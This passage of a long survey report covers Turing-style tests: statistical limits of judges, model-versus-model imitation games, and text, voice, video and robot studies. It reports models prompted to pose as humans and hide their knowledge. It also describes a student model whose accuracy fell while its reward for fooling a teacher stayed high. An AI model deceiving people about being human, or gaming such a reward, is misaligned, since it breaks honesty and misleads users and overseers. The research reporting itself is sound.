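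where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k observations out of 101. The judge is now right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 observations, it would be more than 99.9%. The number of observations needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, as *A game of quantum advantage* (2020) explains for total variation in general, so halving the difference makes the judge wait about four times as long.

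Real observations of one candidate aren't fully independent, so a repeated oddity may tell us less than its first appearance did. If a model's only oddity were a slightly formal tone that some people share, a hundred formal messages might be little better as evidence than ten. The calculation is therefore only a rough estimate of how fast evidence could build up, and the true rate may be slower. It could also be faster, because a majority vote gives a decisive slip the same weight as a faint hint.

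Because observations accumulate, Harnad's lifelong pen-pal is much harder to build than a machine that passes a five-minute test. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) notes that the published passes come from text conversations that lasted minutes and were judged by strangers. A spouse or a colleague has thousands of observations to work with.

### The Generalized Turing Test

Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, turn these ideas into a test in which neither the judge nor the target has to be human. Take any two systems A and B that can exchange messages. One copy of B acts as the judge and talks to a hidden partner. Half the time the partner is another copy of B, and half the time it is A with instructions to imitate B. The judge has to say which. A passes against B, written A ≥ B, if

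probability that B is right ≤ ½ + ε

where ε is the largest advantage the judge may have. If B is a person, this is a Turing test with one hidden partner at a time. Nobody knows what ε should be. Mitropolsky said so in the post that introduced the idea, and suggested that it might depend on how many rounds of conversation the judge gets.

The test could be unfair to a system that has never interacted with its target. Suppose every copy of B stores the same password, and B always asks for it. A system with all of B's abilities would still fail every time because it lacks the password. Mitropolsky and colleagues therefore add a version in which A can first question a copy of B, which lets it get the password and imitate B perfectly. Language models have in effect had this kind of access to people through training on human writing.

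Another version uses an outside judge, D, who is neither the imitator nor the target. This also makes it easier to compare several systems, because the judge in the ordinary version changes with every target. In that version, A may fail against C even if A passes against B and B passes against C. B can imitate C, but A has only shown that it can do what B asked, and B may never have asked it to imitate C. C may also notice something that B missed when judging A.

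Mitropolsky and colleagues prove that the chain does hold under certain conditions. One condition is that B, when judging, sometimes asks its partner to imitate C and then questions it as C would. If B does this in a tenth of its tests, the advantage B had over A is multiplied by ten in the final bound. Current models aren't designed to behave this way. With total variation the chain always holds, but the differences add up. If each of ten models differed from the next by a total variation of 0.05, the first and last could differ by as much as 0.45.

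They tried the test in 2,160 trials with nine language models that were prominent in April 2026. The table gives the share of trials in which each model fooled the others, the share in which it judged correctly, and the average of the two. The last column ranks the models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines ordinary benchmarks.

| Model | Fooled others | Right as judge | Average | Benchmark rank |
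|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% | 81% | 77% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72% | 77% | 75% | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91% | 55% | 73% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% | 68% | 71% | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 75% | 57% | 66% | 6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 57% | 58% | 57% | 5 |
| Mistral Large | 50% | 45% | 47% | 7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 40% | 51% | 45% | 8 |
| Ministral 8B | 38% | 51% | 45% | 9 |

The two rankings almost agree, even though the imitation games used no fixed set of questions. This is some evidence that imitating other systems and detecting imitators both draw on general ability. But the comparison covers only nine models, which differ so much in size that many reasonable tests would rank them similarly. With a tolerance of zero, the chain described above held in just under 60% of cases.

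Whether a model passed depended heavily on the judge. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a copy of itself in 39 of 40 trials but mistook GPT-5.4 for a copy in 40 of 40, so GPT-5.4 passed convincingly. When GPT-5.4 was the judge, it rejected Claude in 39 of 40 trials, but it also rejected 32 of 39 copies of itself. Its overall accuracy was about 58%, so Claude came close to passing mainly because GPT-5.4 couldn't recognise itself. Among outside judges, Claude and Gemini could sort models into a clear order, while DeepSeek and Qwen could not.

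More questions helped the good judges. When Gemini imitated Claude, Claude's success as judge rose from 40% with one question to 90% with three or more. Ministral, judging Gemini, was fooled almost every time however many questions it had. The rules for judging also mattered. Claude caught Gemini's imitation in 22 of 40 trials under the ordinary rules, but in only 1 of 25 when it had to ignore style and identity and ask at least one question about a skill such as mathematics or coding. Claude therefore relied heavily on Gemini's manner, rather than its ability, to detect the imitation.

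Letting the imitator question its target beforehand made Gemini's imitation of Claude almost undetectable, but it made some other imitations worse, apparently because the imitator exaggerated what it had seen.

### Learning by trying to fool a better model

If imitating a capable system requires capability, practising the imitation might make a model more capable. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) tested this with a small "student" model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and a much stronger "teacher", DeepSeek V4 Flash. The student answered questions, and the teacher estimated how likely it was that each answer was its own. The student's reward rose with that estimate. The student received no correct answers and no feedback on whether its own were correct.

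The student's accuracy on new questions rose by 12.4 percentage points in commonsense reasoning, 13.0 in school mathematics, 5.4 in programming and 11.9 in writing database queries. In each subject, the gain was within 3.1 points of the gain from the best alternative training method. The alternatives all used correct answers or judgments of correctness.

The reward worked because the teacher was more likely to claim correct answers. When the researchers broke correct answers with a small change, the teacher became less likely to claim them, and this drop was larger than the shift from adding an irrelevant line of text. Even among programs that failed, the teacher was somewhat more likely to claim the ones that passed more of the checks.

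In one run, with GPT-5 Mini as the teacher, the student's mathematics answers fooled the teacher 85% of the time at the start and 88% at the end, while their measured accuracy fell from 56% to 33%. The student had started writing its final answers in a format that the automatic checker rejected, so its mathematics may not have got much worse. But the teacher didn't catch the change in format. A student trained this way learns only from the differences its teacher detects, and this teacher detected few even at the start.

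### Why "no difference found" is weak evidence

An experimenter can show that a machine is distinguishable from a human by finding a difference. A test that finds none doesn't prove that they are indistinguishable, because the test may have been too small or the judges may not have been trying.

Suppose the judges really do have a 5-point advantage, and we want an 80% chance of detecting it with the usual two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of independent trials needed is about

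n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 780

Here 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. The square root reflects how much results vary when judges are right 55% of the time. Detecting a 1-point advantage would take almost 20,000 trials.

The Finnish test had 36 final verdicts, of which 17 were right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. Segersven and Henttonen had said in advance that the model would pass if the judges' accuracy didn't differ significantly from chance, and it passed. But with 36 verdicts, judges would need to be right about three-quarters of the time for a statistical test to have an 80% probability of detecting that they were doing better than guessing. Using fewer judges would make it even easier for a machine to pass under this rule. Judges also did worse than chance when they relied on language and better than chance when they relied on signs of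 a personal life, a difference that the overall average obscures.

A better approach, called equivalence testing, is to state how large a difference would matter and then test whether the true difference is smaller. *BEAGLE* (2026) used it on a system that simulates students' work. In 852 judgments, 71 people were right 52.8% of the time, just short of significantly better than chance. The researchers then showed that the judges' sensitivity was probably below a limit they had set, equivalent to about 56% accuracy. This is much more informative than a non-significant result, but 56% may be too high a limit for a long acquaintance, because a judge who is right 56% of the time on one observation would be right almost 89% of the time on a majority of 101 independent ones.

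Someone still has to choose the limit, and a generous limit is easy to pass. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids this problem by reporting the smallest limit that the data can support. For the Finnish verdicts, counting "undecided" as half right, that limit would be an advantage of about 15 points over chance. The test can rule out that the judges were right more than about 65% of the time, which is useful but far from showing that they were guessing.

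Judges who guess carelessly will also average about 50%, however many trials are run, which is why some tests include a machine that is known to be bad. Jones and Bergen used ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, which the judges picked as the human only 23% of the time. The judges were evidently paying attention and could detect at least some machines. The Finnish test had no such control, so its judges' 50% is harder to interpret.

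ELIZA is a crude check, however, because judges who can detect it may still miss a machine with subtler flaws. A better control would be a series of machines with progressively smaller known flaws, to find the point at which judges stop noticing. Rahimov and colleagues also think the ELIZA result reflects badly on the experiment, since almost a quarter of verdicts favoured a program that attentive judges ought to catch.

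### Judges who can inspect, measure and wait

Physical action gives a judge more evidence than a text chat does. The judge can film a robot wiping a table, weigh what it leaves in the cloth, or hand it a wet plate to see how it adjusts its grip. The judge can also ask it to repeat the same movement a hundred times. People vary from one attempt to the next, so a robot that followed exactly the same path every time would be identifiable even if each attempt looked perfectly human. A motion sensor may take hundreds of readings a second, but readings from a single movement are too closely related to count as hundreds of independent observations.

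Extra evidence never hurts the best possible judge, so each additional instrument can only make the test harder to pass. With enough instruments, a judge could probably tell any robot from a person, just as they could tell any two people apart by their handwriting or walk. The definition therefore needs to specify what the judge may examine. A robot that cleans a kitchen might pass if the judge is a householder who sees only the clean kitchen, but fail if the judge is a neighbour watching through the window or an engineer with a force sensor.

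Waiting is harder to restrict, because people who live or work with a robot will see it every day. Suppose a judge makes one independent guess a day for a year and goes with the majority. For that final verdict to be right no more than 60% of the time, the judge's accuracy on any one day has to stay below about 50.7%. Detecting such a small advantage over chance would take more than 40,000 one-day trials. Testing the 60% limit directly would take about 190 trials, but each would last a year.

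## Tests of speech: text, voice and video

No program ever won the silver or gold medal of the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest that ran from 1991 to 2019, according to *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025). The silver medal came with $25,000 and required a program to fool half the judges in a three-party test, for which the organisers tried time limits from 5 to 25 minutes. The gold medal came with $100,000 and required a program to pass a version of Harnad's Total Turing Test.

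### Five minutes of text

The fullest account of a machine passing a Turing test in text is *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), by Jones and Bergen of the University of California San Diego. It extends their March 2025 preprint, whose main result for GPT-4.5 appears earlier in this report.

The participants were 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human the judge was trying to identify. The judge saw two chats side by side, could send each partner one message at a time, and had five minutes to decide which was human. This produced 1,023 usable games. A typical conversation contained eight messages, so most judges decided after about four replies from each partner.

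The language models played under one of two prompts, the written instructions a model receives before a conversation. The basic prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human. It also included some recent news and the rules that people had seen. The persona prompt added a character, a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. GPT-4o, an older model, received only the basic prompt, and ELIZA, the rule-based chatbot, needed none.

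The table gives the win rates, along with those from a later study in which the games lasted 15 minutes.

| Machine | Students, 5 min | Online workers, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Online workers, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
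| GPT-4.5, basic | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, basic | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 beat the real people in both groups. Meta's LLaMa roughly matched them overall, at 56%, but it lost narrowly among the students and won clearly among the online workers. The students were generally better judges, perhaps because they could ask each other about campus life, but they still chose GPT-4.5 over their fellow students more than two-thirds of the time.

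Judges rarely tested their partners' intelligence. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%, but asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Judges were right most often when they typed something bizarre, such as a string of nonsense, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override a model's instructions. These tactics were rare, and the people who used them may just have been better judges. Questions about the weather and human experiences were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen suggest that people have written so much about experiences such as being in love, or feeling the wind on their faces, that a model can easily imitate what they say.

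The judges' reasons were also mostly about manner. They cited language style in 27% of verdicts and the flow of the conversation in 23%. Verdicts were more reliable when judges based them on how a partner handled questions, such as by always asking one back, or on the partner not knowing something an AI should know. A model therefore has to hide some of its knowledge to pass. Some judges chose ELIZA as the human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude.

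### What the persona prompt contributed

The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, so the people who wrote it arguably deserve some of the credit. They tried five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study before choosing which to use. In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's press release about the paper, Bergen says that the models can appear human-like but may be less able to work out what that would take.

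Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some kind of instruction. A model with no prompt would fail for the trivial reason that it would admit to being an AI, and its developers could train it to play the persona without being told to. That seems right for the indistinguishability definition, which concerns what a model can do, whether or not it needs prompting, and actors need direction too. But GPT-4.5 had been told its goal and the rules of the game and still couldn't infer how to behave, which most people would count as a limit on its abilities.

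The Finnish test mentioned earlier suggests that newer models have less of this problem. Segersven and Henttonen gave ChatGPT 5.2 the description of the experiment that the human players received, and asked it to write a prompt that would help a language model play the imitator well. They used that prompt in every game. Judges couldn't reliably pick out the model, even though Segersven and Henttonen had expected it to struggle with Finnish, which has a wide gap between formal and everyday language.

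The researchers did help the model in one way, by telling it to roughly match the word count of the human's reply to the same question, which removed length as a clue. The sample was also small. Still, it's hard to attribute this result to a researcher's skill at inventing characters.

### Longer conversations

Critics of these tests often say five minutes is too short. Jones and Bergen responded with another 396 games in which players had to continue for 15 minutes, and the typical conversation grew from 8 messages to 22. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. As before, both language models passed.

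GPT-5's 59% and GPT-4.5's 73% come from different models, so the gap between them may not reflect the longer test. LLaMa is a better comparison because it played the same persona against online workers in both studies. Its win rate fell from 65% to 56%, while ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. Neither change is large enough to rule out chance. If the drops are real, ten more minutes helped the judges somewhat, but not enough to beat either language model.

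Temtsin and colleagues got the opposite result when they let judges take as long as they wanted. The judge and the human partner sat in separate rooms at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. Judges took about 14 minutes on average and correctly identified the machine, GPT-4-Turbo, in 36 of 37 games.

The researchers also ran 37 games in Turing's original man-and-woman form. Judges took 24 minutes on average and were right only 16 times. On Copeland's reading of Turing's scoring rule, the machine had to fool judges about as often as the men did to pass, and it fooled them far less often.

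Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain why machines have passed in other studies. Their data offer little support for this, since longer games didn't lead to significantly more correct verdicts. GPT-5 also passed in games slightly longer than the average in their study. Differences in models and prompts seem a more likely explanation. GPT-4-Turbo is much older than GPT-5 and was told to use formal language, whereas the persona prompt included an instruction to use slang. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o, a later model than GPT-4-Turbo, lost 79% of its games even though they lasted only five minutes.

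The length of a game is also a poor measure of how much a judge has seen. The Finnish games took between 30 and 100 minutes, but every participant was answering someone else's questions while asking their own, and the median judge asked only five. Judges saw about as many replies in the five-minute American games, and more than twice as many in the 15-minute ones.

### Voice

Text leaves out most of what we notice when somebody talks. *Human or Machine?*, cited earlier for its comparison of human and AI judges, tested nine speech-to-speech systems, which listen to a voice and answer with one. They included voice versions of GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Twenty-eight volunteers held short conversations with the systems in a recording studio, in English or Chinese. Then 397 other people listened to recordings of 20 to 60 seconds and said whether the second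 speaker was a human or a machine, making 2,968 judgments in all.

No system passed. Listeners judged real people to be human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. They judged the systems to be human between 7% and 31% of the time, and the Chinese model Kimi-K1.5 got the highest result, in English.

The researchers removed several clues that would have made the machines easier to identify. They discarded recordings in which a system said what it was, and left out many human conversations in which people interrupted each other, because the systems often couldn't do that. They also evened out pauses and volume. The listeners couldn't ask questions, so a system only had to sound human in a conversation with somebody else.

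To find out what had given the systems away, 36 graduate students rated recordings on 18 dimensions, from 1 for machine-like to 5 for human-like, and experts then checked the ratings. The systems came close to people on three of them: remembering what had been said, staying logical and pronouncing words correctly. Their weaknesses were mostly in how they spoke:

- Their rhythm was too regular, their intonation unnatural, and they stressed the wrong words or none.
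- They rarely said "um", hedged with words like "probably", or made breathing sounds.
- Their words showed less natural emotion than people's, and their voices showed even less than their words.
- They agreed, thanked and apologised too much, and spoke in the formal style of written text. One example is a system that greets a plan to spend five days in Korea as a fantastic choice.

The last of these could reveal a model in text too, and a persona prompt might correct it. The others mostly concern sound. The experiment included two text-to-speech programs that read out scripts, some closely based on the real conversations. Listeners judged these voices to be human between 26% and 38% of the time. This was better than most of the live systems but far below the rate for people, so natural wording wasn't enough to hide an artificial voice.

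All nine systems date from 2024 or 2025, so the result is weak evidence about the best voices available at the end of 2026. It does show that passing in text doesn't guarantee passing aloud.

### Video

Video adds a face, which gives a machine more ways to fail. Tavus' *Griffin*, published on 1 October 2026, announces a model that holds live video calls through an artificial face and voice. Tavus describes it as the first model to pass a real-time video Turing test. In the company's own study, 48% of participants thought after a one-minute call that they had spoken to a real person.

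In the study, 26 of the 54 participants took Griffin for a person. Tavus's previous system had convinced only 1 person in 41. According to Infobae's *Una IA convenció a la mitad de quienes hablaron con ella* (2026), Tavus recruited people through a research platform and told them that they would talk to another participant about what they expected from the year. It did not warn them that they might meet a machine, and asked only in a survey at the end whether they had suspected one.

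Infobae correctly objects that the study wasn't a Turing test, because nobody was acting as a judge. People who expect a human have little reason to look for flaws, so the study measured how well Griffin avoids arousing suspicion, not how well it fools people who are already suspicious. The result is still useful because victims of scam calls aren't warned either.

The final question may also have worked against Griffin by making some participants reconsider. Mediasat's *Tavus says its Griffin AI passed a Turing test over video* (2026) reports that more than half of the participants said it had never occurred to them that they might not be talking to a person. If that means more than half of all 54, at least two of them answered "AI" without having suspected it during the call. Most of those who did become suspicious did so within 20 seconds.

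A larger problem is that neither Tavus nor the press accounts mention a comparison group who talked to real people. Without one, nobody knows how often participants would have taken a *human* for a machine. Suppose they would have accepted real people 87% of the time, as listeners did in the English voice test. If half the callers were people and half were Griffin, participants would be right in

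(87% + 52%) / 2 ≈ 70%

of calls, which is far above chance. If they accepted people less often than that, Griffin would come closer to passing. The sample is also small enough that the true figure for Griffin could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 61%.

A separate test from the chipmaker Nvidia does include scores for people. Mediasat reports that Griffin-Lite, the version in the study, scored 3.83 out of 5 for its voice and facial behaviour, against 3.92 for people, and 3.73 for perceiving the other person, against 4.20. But a language model assigns these scores according to fixed criteria, and nearly equal scores don't mean that a person couldn't tell Griffin-Lite from a human.

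### Better judges

Almost all the human judges so far had no special training, which is the other reason critics call these tests too easy. The evidence on whether expertise helps is mixed. Jones and Bergen found no consistent link between judges' accuracy and how much they said they knew about language models or how often they used chatbots. In *Human or Machine?*, however, the listeners most familiar with AI were right 79% of the time, compared with 64% for the least familiar.

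Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI models on six tasks for *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2026. Three tasks involved language (captioning a picture, word association and conversation) and three involved vision (estimating colours, detecting objects and predicting where people direct their attention). The researchers then ran 72,191 tests in which a judge saw an answer and said whether it came from a person or an AI. There were 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges.

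In the conversations, human judges correctly labelled 66% of human contributions and 47% of AI ones. With equal numbers of each, their overall accuracy was 56.5%. Accuracy was the same for captions and 52.5% for word associations. Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI can nearly pass as human in the language and vision tasks. This is impressive given the age of some of the models, which include GPT-3 and BlenderBot, but a one-word association gives a judge very little evidence.

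Judges were better at detecting AI speakers when they had a person to compare them with. They took AI speakers for human 57% of the time in conversations between two AIs, but 44% of the time when the other speaker was a person. This fits the usual view that a three-party test is harder for the machine. Extending some conversations from 24 contributions to 48 made little difference overall, although the most advanced models became somewhat easier to detect.

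Zhang and colleagues also gave the language tasks to 33 AI experts, who recognised AI answers more often than ordinary judges did. The experts judged short samples and couldn't ask their own questions. They might do much better if they could, since nonsense and jailbreaks worked so well for the few judges who tried them in the American games. In the Finnish test, too, questions about the known abilities and limits of language models led to more right answers than wrong ones, though the advantage fell just short of statistical significance.

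Knowing the subject of the conversation may help a judge recognize a model as much as knowing about AI does. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers in which the model handled climbing slang and facts well but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. This seems to conflict with the American finding that questions about human experience are nearly useless. The difference is probably that climbers know what a real answer sounds like, while a stranger who asks about love will accept almost any fluent answer.

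AI systems can be very bad or very good judges, depending on whether they were trained for the task. In a study at Université Paris Cité, chatbots acting as judges detected other chatbots in only 3 of 98 trials. *Human or Machine?* found a similar bias toward answering "human" in several of its nine AI judges. The audio version of GPT-4o called 96% of the human recordings human, but it detected only 27% of the speech-to-speech systems and less than 1% of the text-to-speech voices. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate of the nine, at 63%. Machines produced about two-thirds of the recordings, so a judge who always answered "machine" would have been more accurate than all nine.

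The same researchers then trained one of the poor judges, Qwen2.5-Omni, to rate recordings on the 18 dimensions and to base its verdict on those ratings. Its accuracy rose from 42% to 96%, compared with 73% for people. The trained model did equally well on recordings from other collections, including noisy telephone calls. Zhang and colleagues also found that simple machine-learning programs, once trained, were much better judges than people.

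A model that passes with human judges might therefore fail immediately when a trained program is the judge. It isn't clear whether this has happened yet to a model playing a persona in text, but Jones and Bergen have published the transcripts of their games, so other researchers could train a program on them to test this.

### Hours of questioning

Jones and Bergen leave tests of an hour or more, and tests with experts in AI or psychology as judges, to future work. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the futurist Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and they agreed on rules for a test of roughly this difficulty. Each of three judges interviews the computer and three people for two hours each. To pass, the computer has to convince at least two of the judges that it is human. It also has to do at least as well as two of the people when the judges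 rank all four by how human they seem.

The bet has about three years left, and none of the results above would settle it. Each interview in the bet lasts two hours, while GPT-5's games lasted 15 minutes, which the judge had to divide between two partners. That difference is too large to extrapolate across safely. LLaMa's lower win rate in the longer games suggests that judges benefit from extra time, but GPT-5 still won its 15-minute games comfortably.

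Models can currently match people in typed conversation with strangers for about a quarter of an hour, if the judges are ordinary people and the model is given a suitable persona. In published tests of voice, the systems failed within a minute, and no published evidence shows a model passing as human on a video call with a judge who is looking for a machine. Whether models have met the "speech" half of the definition, even briefly, therefore depends on whether typing counts as speech.

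## Tests of physical action

Turing hid his players in another room so that the machine's appearance couldn't give it away. A judge who watches a robot clear a table usually knows it is a robot before it starts. A test of whether a machine acts like a person has to keep the machine's appearance from affecting the verdict.

One solution is to have the human and the machine control the same robot body. The human controls it from a distance, which is called teleoperation, and the judge guesses whether a person or a program is in control. Another solution is to hide the robot and show the judge only the results of its work, such as a tidy room. Instead of using either method, roboticists mostly record whether the robot completed the job and how long it took, which measures competence but not resemblance to a human.

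### The same robot, with and without a human operator

*Human-like behavioral variability blurs the distinction between a human and a machine* (Ciardo, De Tommaso and Wykowska, 2022) describes an experiment with iCub, a humanoid robot about the size of a small child. Participants took part in pairs but in separate rooms, each sitting beside an iCub. Each participant and robot played the joint Simon task, a game in which two players watch a screen and each press a button in response to their own signals. Sometimes the other participant's button presses controlled the robot, and sometimes a program did. Participants had to tell which from the timing of the presses alone, according to *Human-like features in robot behaviour*, an account from the Italian Institute of Technology, where the researchers worked.

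The program slightly varied an average human response that the researchers had measured earlier. Its reaction times stayed within the human range, but their distribution had a different shape from that of human reaction times.

Participants recognised the human operator more often than chance but couldn't tell when the program was in control, which Ciardo and colleagues counted as passing a nonverbal Turing test. They suggest that people take a human range of variation in timing as a hint of humanness. The shape of a distribution of delays is hard to notice during a game, although a robot that always pressed its button after the same delay would have been easy to catch.

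Still, participants must have noticed some difference. Suppose they were right 60% of the time about the human and 50% of the time about the program. Their overall accuracy would be 55%, a distinguishing advantage of 5 points over chance. The program therefore passed under a lenient rule, which counts only the rounds the machine played, and a judge given enough rounds could probably have told it from a person.

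Pressing a button is about the smallest action a robot can perform. *React to This (RTT)* (Zhang, Etesam and Lim, 2025) proposed a test that allows a much wider range of actions. A judge interacts nonverbally with a character for one minute, then says whether it was teleoperated or autonomous. An autonomous character passes if most judges think a person was controlling it.

In their first experiment, the researchers told twenty adults that six animated characters on a large screen were autonomous, but a hidden person controlled all of them through face and body tracking. The characters included a penguin, a banana and a toilet, and each participant spent a minute with each one. Participants raised an arm to see if the character would copy them, moved sideways to see if it would follow, threw pretend punches, and tried to peel the banana. They started about nine interactions a minute, so a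 judge of physical behaviour can collect evidence much faster than one waiting for typed replies.

Only 8 of the 20 participants suspected that a person was controlling any of the characters. Real people would therefore have failed the test, although the false information given at the start must have influenced the answers. Nobody suspected the banana or the toilet, perhaps because people expect little of such characters. Network delays also made the results harder to interpret. Some participants took quick reactions as a sign of a human operator, but one took them as a sign of a program.

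*AI or Human?* (Hriscu, Sanfeliu and Garrell, 2025) used IVO, a two-armed physical robot in Barcelona that could both talk and move. Participants asked IVO about a university building in one task and decided whether to hand it a parcel in the other. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini controlled the robot for 17 people, and a human operator did so for another 17. Each participant did both tasks twice and judged each time whether an AI or a human was in control.

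Participants correctly judged whether a human or GPT-4o-mini was in control 52% of the time, which is close to chance, so the model appeared to pass. They thought a human was in control in only 15 of the 68 interactions with the model and 18 of the 68 with a real human. The model was hard to distinguish from the human operators mainly because the human operators also seemed like machines.

The design of the experiment explains much of this. The human operators typed their replies, and the robot read them out in the same synthetic voice it used for the model's. The operators also had to follow instructions about what to say. The researchers delayed the model's replies to imitate typing, and many participants cited slow responses as a reason for suspecting AI. The robot's movements couldn't help participants tell the two apart, because the human and the model triggered the same prepared routines,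 such as extending an arm for the parcel. The experiment mainly tested conversation, along with a few decisions about when to move.

Teleoperation makes the comparison fairer, but it also lowers the standard. People are clumsier when they work a robot's pincers through a screen than when they use their own hands, so a program could match the operator and still fall far short of an unassisted human. This handicap is reasonable if the aim is to judge the model rather than the robot's hardware. None of these three studies had a person and a program take turns controlling the same robot while it cooked or mended something, which would have been more revealing.

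### A tidy house and a cooked dinner

Jim Fan, a director of AI at Nvidia, instead presented a test that hides the robot from the judge, in a talk published as Sequoia Capital's *The Physical Turing Test* (2025). In the version recorded in Radical Ventures' *Jim Fan on The Future of Robotics and Embodied AI*, you hold a large party that leaves your home in a mess, go out to work, and return to a clean house and a cooked dinner. The robot passes if "you cannot tell whether a human or a robot did the task," as Fan put it at a 2026 event covered in humanoid.guide's *Jim Fan in Three Minutes* (2026).

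A household test is harder to pass the more closely someone inspects the house. Slow work, for example, may go unnoticed. *ACT-2 Preview* (2026), from the startup Sunday, reports that the company's home robot takes a median of 2 minutes 13 seconds to fold a garment and add it to the stack. Many people would be quicker, but the robot could still fold about 200 garments in an eight-hour day. An inspector would have to watch it work, in person or on camera, to notice that it was slow.

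Breakages are weak evidence that a machine did the work, because people break things too. An inspector would have to know how often a person chips a glass while clearing up after a party, or look for damage that no human hand would cause, such as the marks of a metal gripper on a carton. A colander in the wrong cupboard is also ambiguous, because a hired cleaner wouldn't know where it belongs either. The person used for comparison therefore has to be as new to the house as the machine.

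An inspector would learn more from improvised solutions. Before leaving, the householder could hide the washing-up liquid, trip a fuse, or leave a broken glass under the sofa. A person would look for another detergent or check the fuse box, and might leave a note about the glass. Arranging these problems gives the householder roughly the power that Turing's interrogator had in choosing the questions. The roboticist Jonathan Roberts thinks the hardest part of household work for a robot is recognising that something hasn't gone to plan and then deciding what to do next.

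Sunday's folding results show how someone could run a small version of Fan's test today. Annotators scored each completed fold out of five, taking off a star for each kind of flaw, such as edges that differed by more than two inches. The average score was 4.72. Sunday also showed the robot and a person folding matching garments side by side, and judged the folds to be similar. The next step would be to give judges only the finished stacks and ask who folded them.

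Results alone can't show whether the robot worked by itself. A hidden operator could have controlled the robot while it made dinner, or the robot could have let in a cleaning company to do the work. A test of the model has to rule out both, even though a householder may not care.

### Coffee, keys and socks

When roboticists count only successes, they do not measure how closely a robot resembles a human. Roberts describes how two robots beat Usain Bolt's 100-metre record of 9.58 seconds at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026. The faster one finished in 9.39 seconds, a speed that would give it away in a test of whether it could pass for a person.

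The best-known success test is making coffee. In 2007, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak predicted that no robot would ever be able to make coffee in an unfamiliar house. Ben Goertzel and colleagues proposed this task as a test for AGI in 2012. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's article *What is AGI?*, the robot has to enter an average American house, identify the coffee machine, work out what the buttons do, and find the coffee.

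Robots can now do several parts of this test. An earlier Sunday model learned to operate a consumer espresso machine, and Sunday says that pressing down the coffee grounds in mid-air required both arms and millimetre precision. But the test also requires figuring out an unfamiliar machine, which learning to use one particular machine doesn't demonstrate. Sunday's newer model is also learning to make coffee, though Sunday hasn't yet tested this skill to the standard it set for laundry.

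Separate work has advanced the searching and planning. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) connected OpenAI's GPT Astra to a Unitree G1 humanoid in a kitchen it had never seen. They gave Astra a memory of where things were and ready-made skills, including walking, picking things up and opening drawers, but no training in that kitchen. The robot gathered the coffee bags into one place and threw away cartons of spoiled milk and juice. In another demonstration, it fetched someone's medicine, which was out of sight when they asked for it. Neither demonstration included making coffee, and two demonstrations can't establish a success rate. Still, a robot that combined these abilities with Sunday's could plausibly pass the coffee test soon.

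The roboticist Benjie Holson wanted harder and more varied chores for robots. In September 2025 he demonstrated 15 tasks for a "Humanoid Olympic Games", with a bronze, silver and gold task in each of five events. He expected the most difficult to take robots a year to a year and a half. Within about three months the company Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of the 15, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. Another company, Sunday, completed a bronze task, rolling up matched socks.

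The table shows how far Physical Intelligence got in each event, according to the company's own account, *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025).

| Event | Hardest task completed | Not completed |
|---|---|---|
| Doors | Gold: go through a self-closing door with a lever handle | – |
| Laundry | Silver: turn a sock inside out | Gold: turn a dress shirt the right way out and hang it up |
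| Tools | Gold: use a key | – |
| Fingertips | Silver: pick up pretend dog mess with a bag | Gold: peel an orange |
| Wet work | Gold: clean a greasy pan | – |

The robot's gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve. The robot peeled an orange, but only with a metal tool, which broke the rules. Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics* reports that a Chinese company's robot peeled oranges, unlocked doors and turned socks up to 35% faster than Physical Intelligence's robot.

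Holson had picked tasks that seemed to need a sense of touch or many-fingered hands. Physical Intelligence used cameras and simple pincers. When spreading peanut butter, its robot judged the force from how far the knife bent and how much the bread squashed. Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away, and now says at least six.

Completing a task once is much easier than doing it reliably. Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded in 52% of attempts on average. The company trained its general-purpose model further for each task, usually with less than nine hours of new data. Holson warns that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make the model fail. A commenter on Holson's blog, General Robots, objected that developers can train a robot to do almost any fixed task if they collect enough demonstrations, so a list of fixed tasks may be a poor measure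 of general ability.

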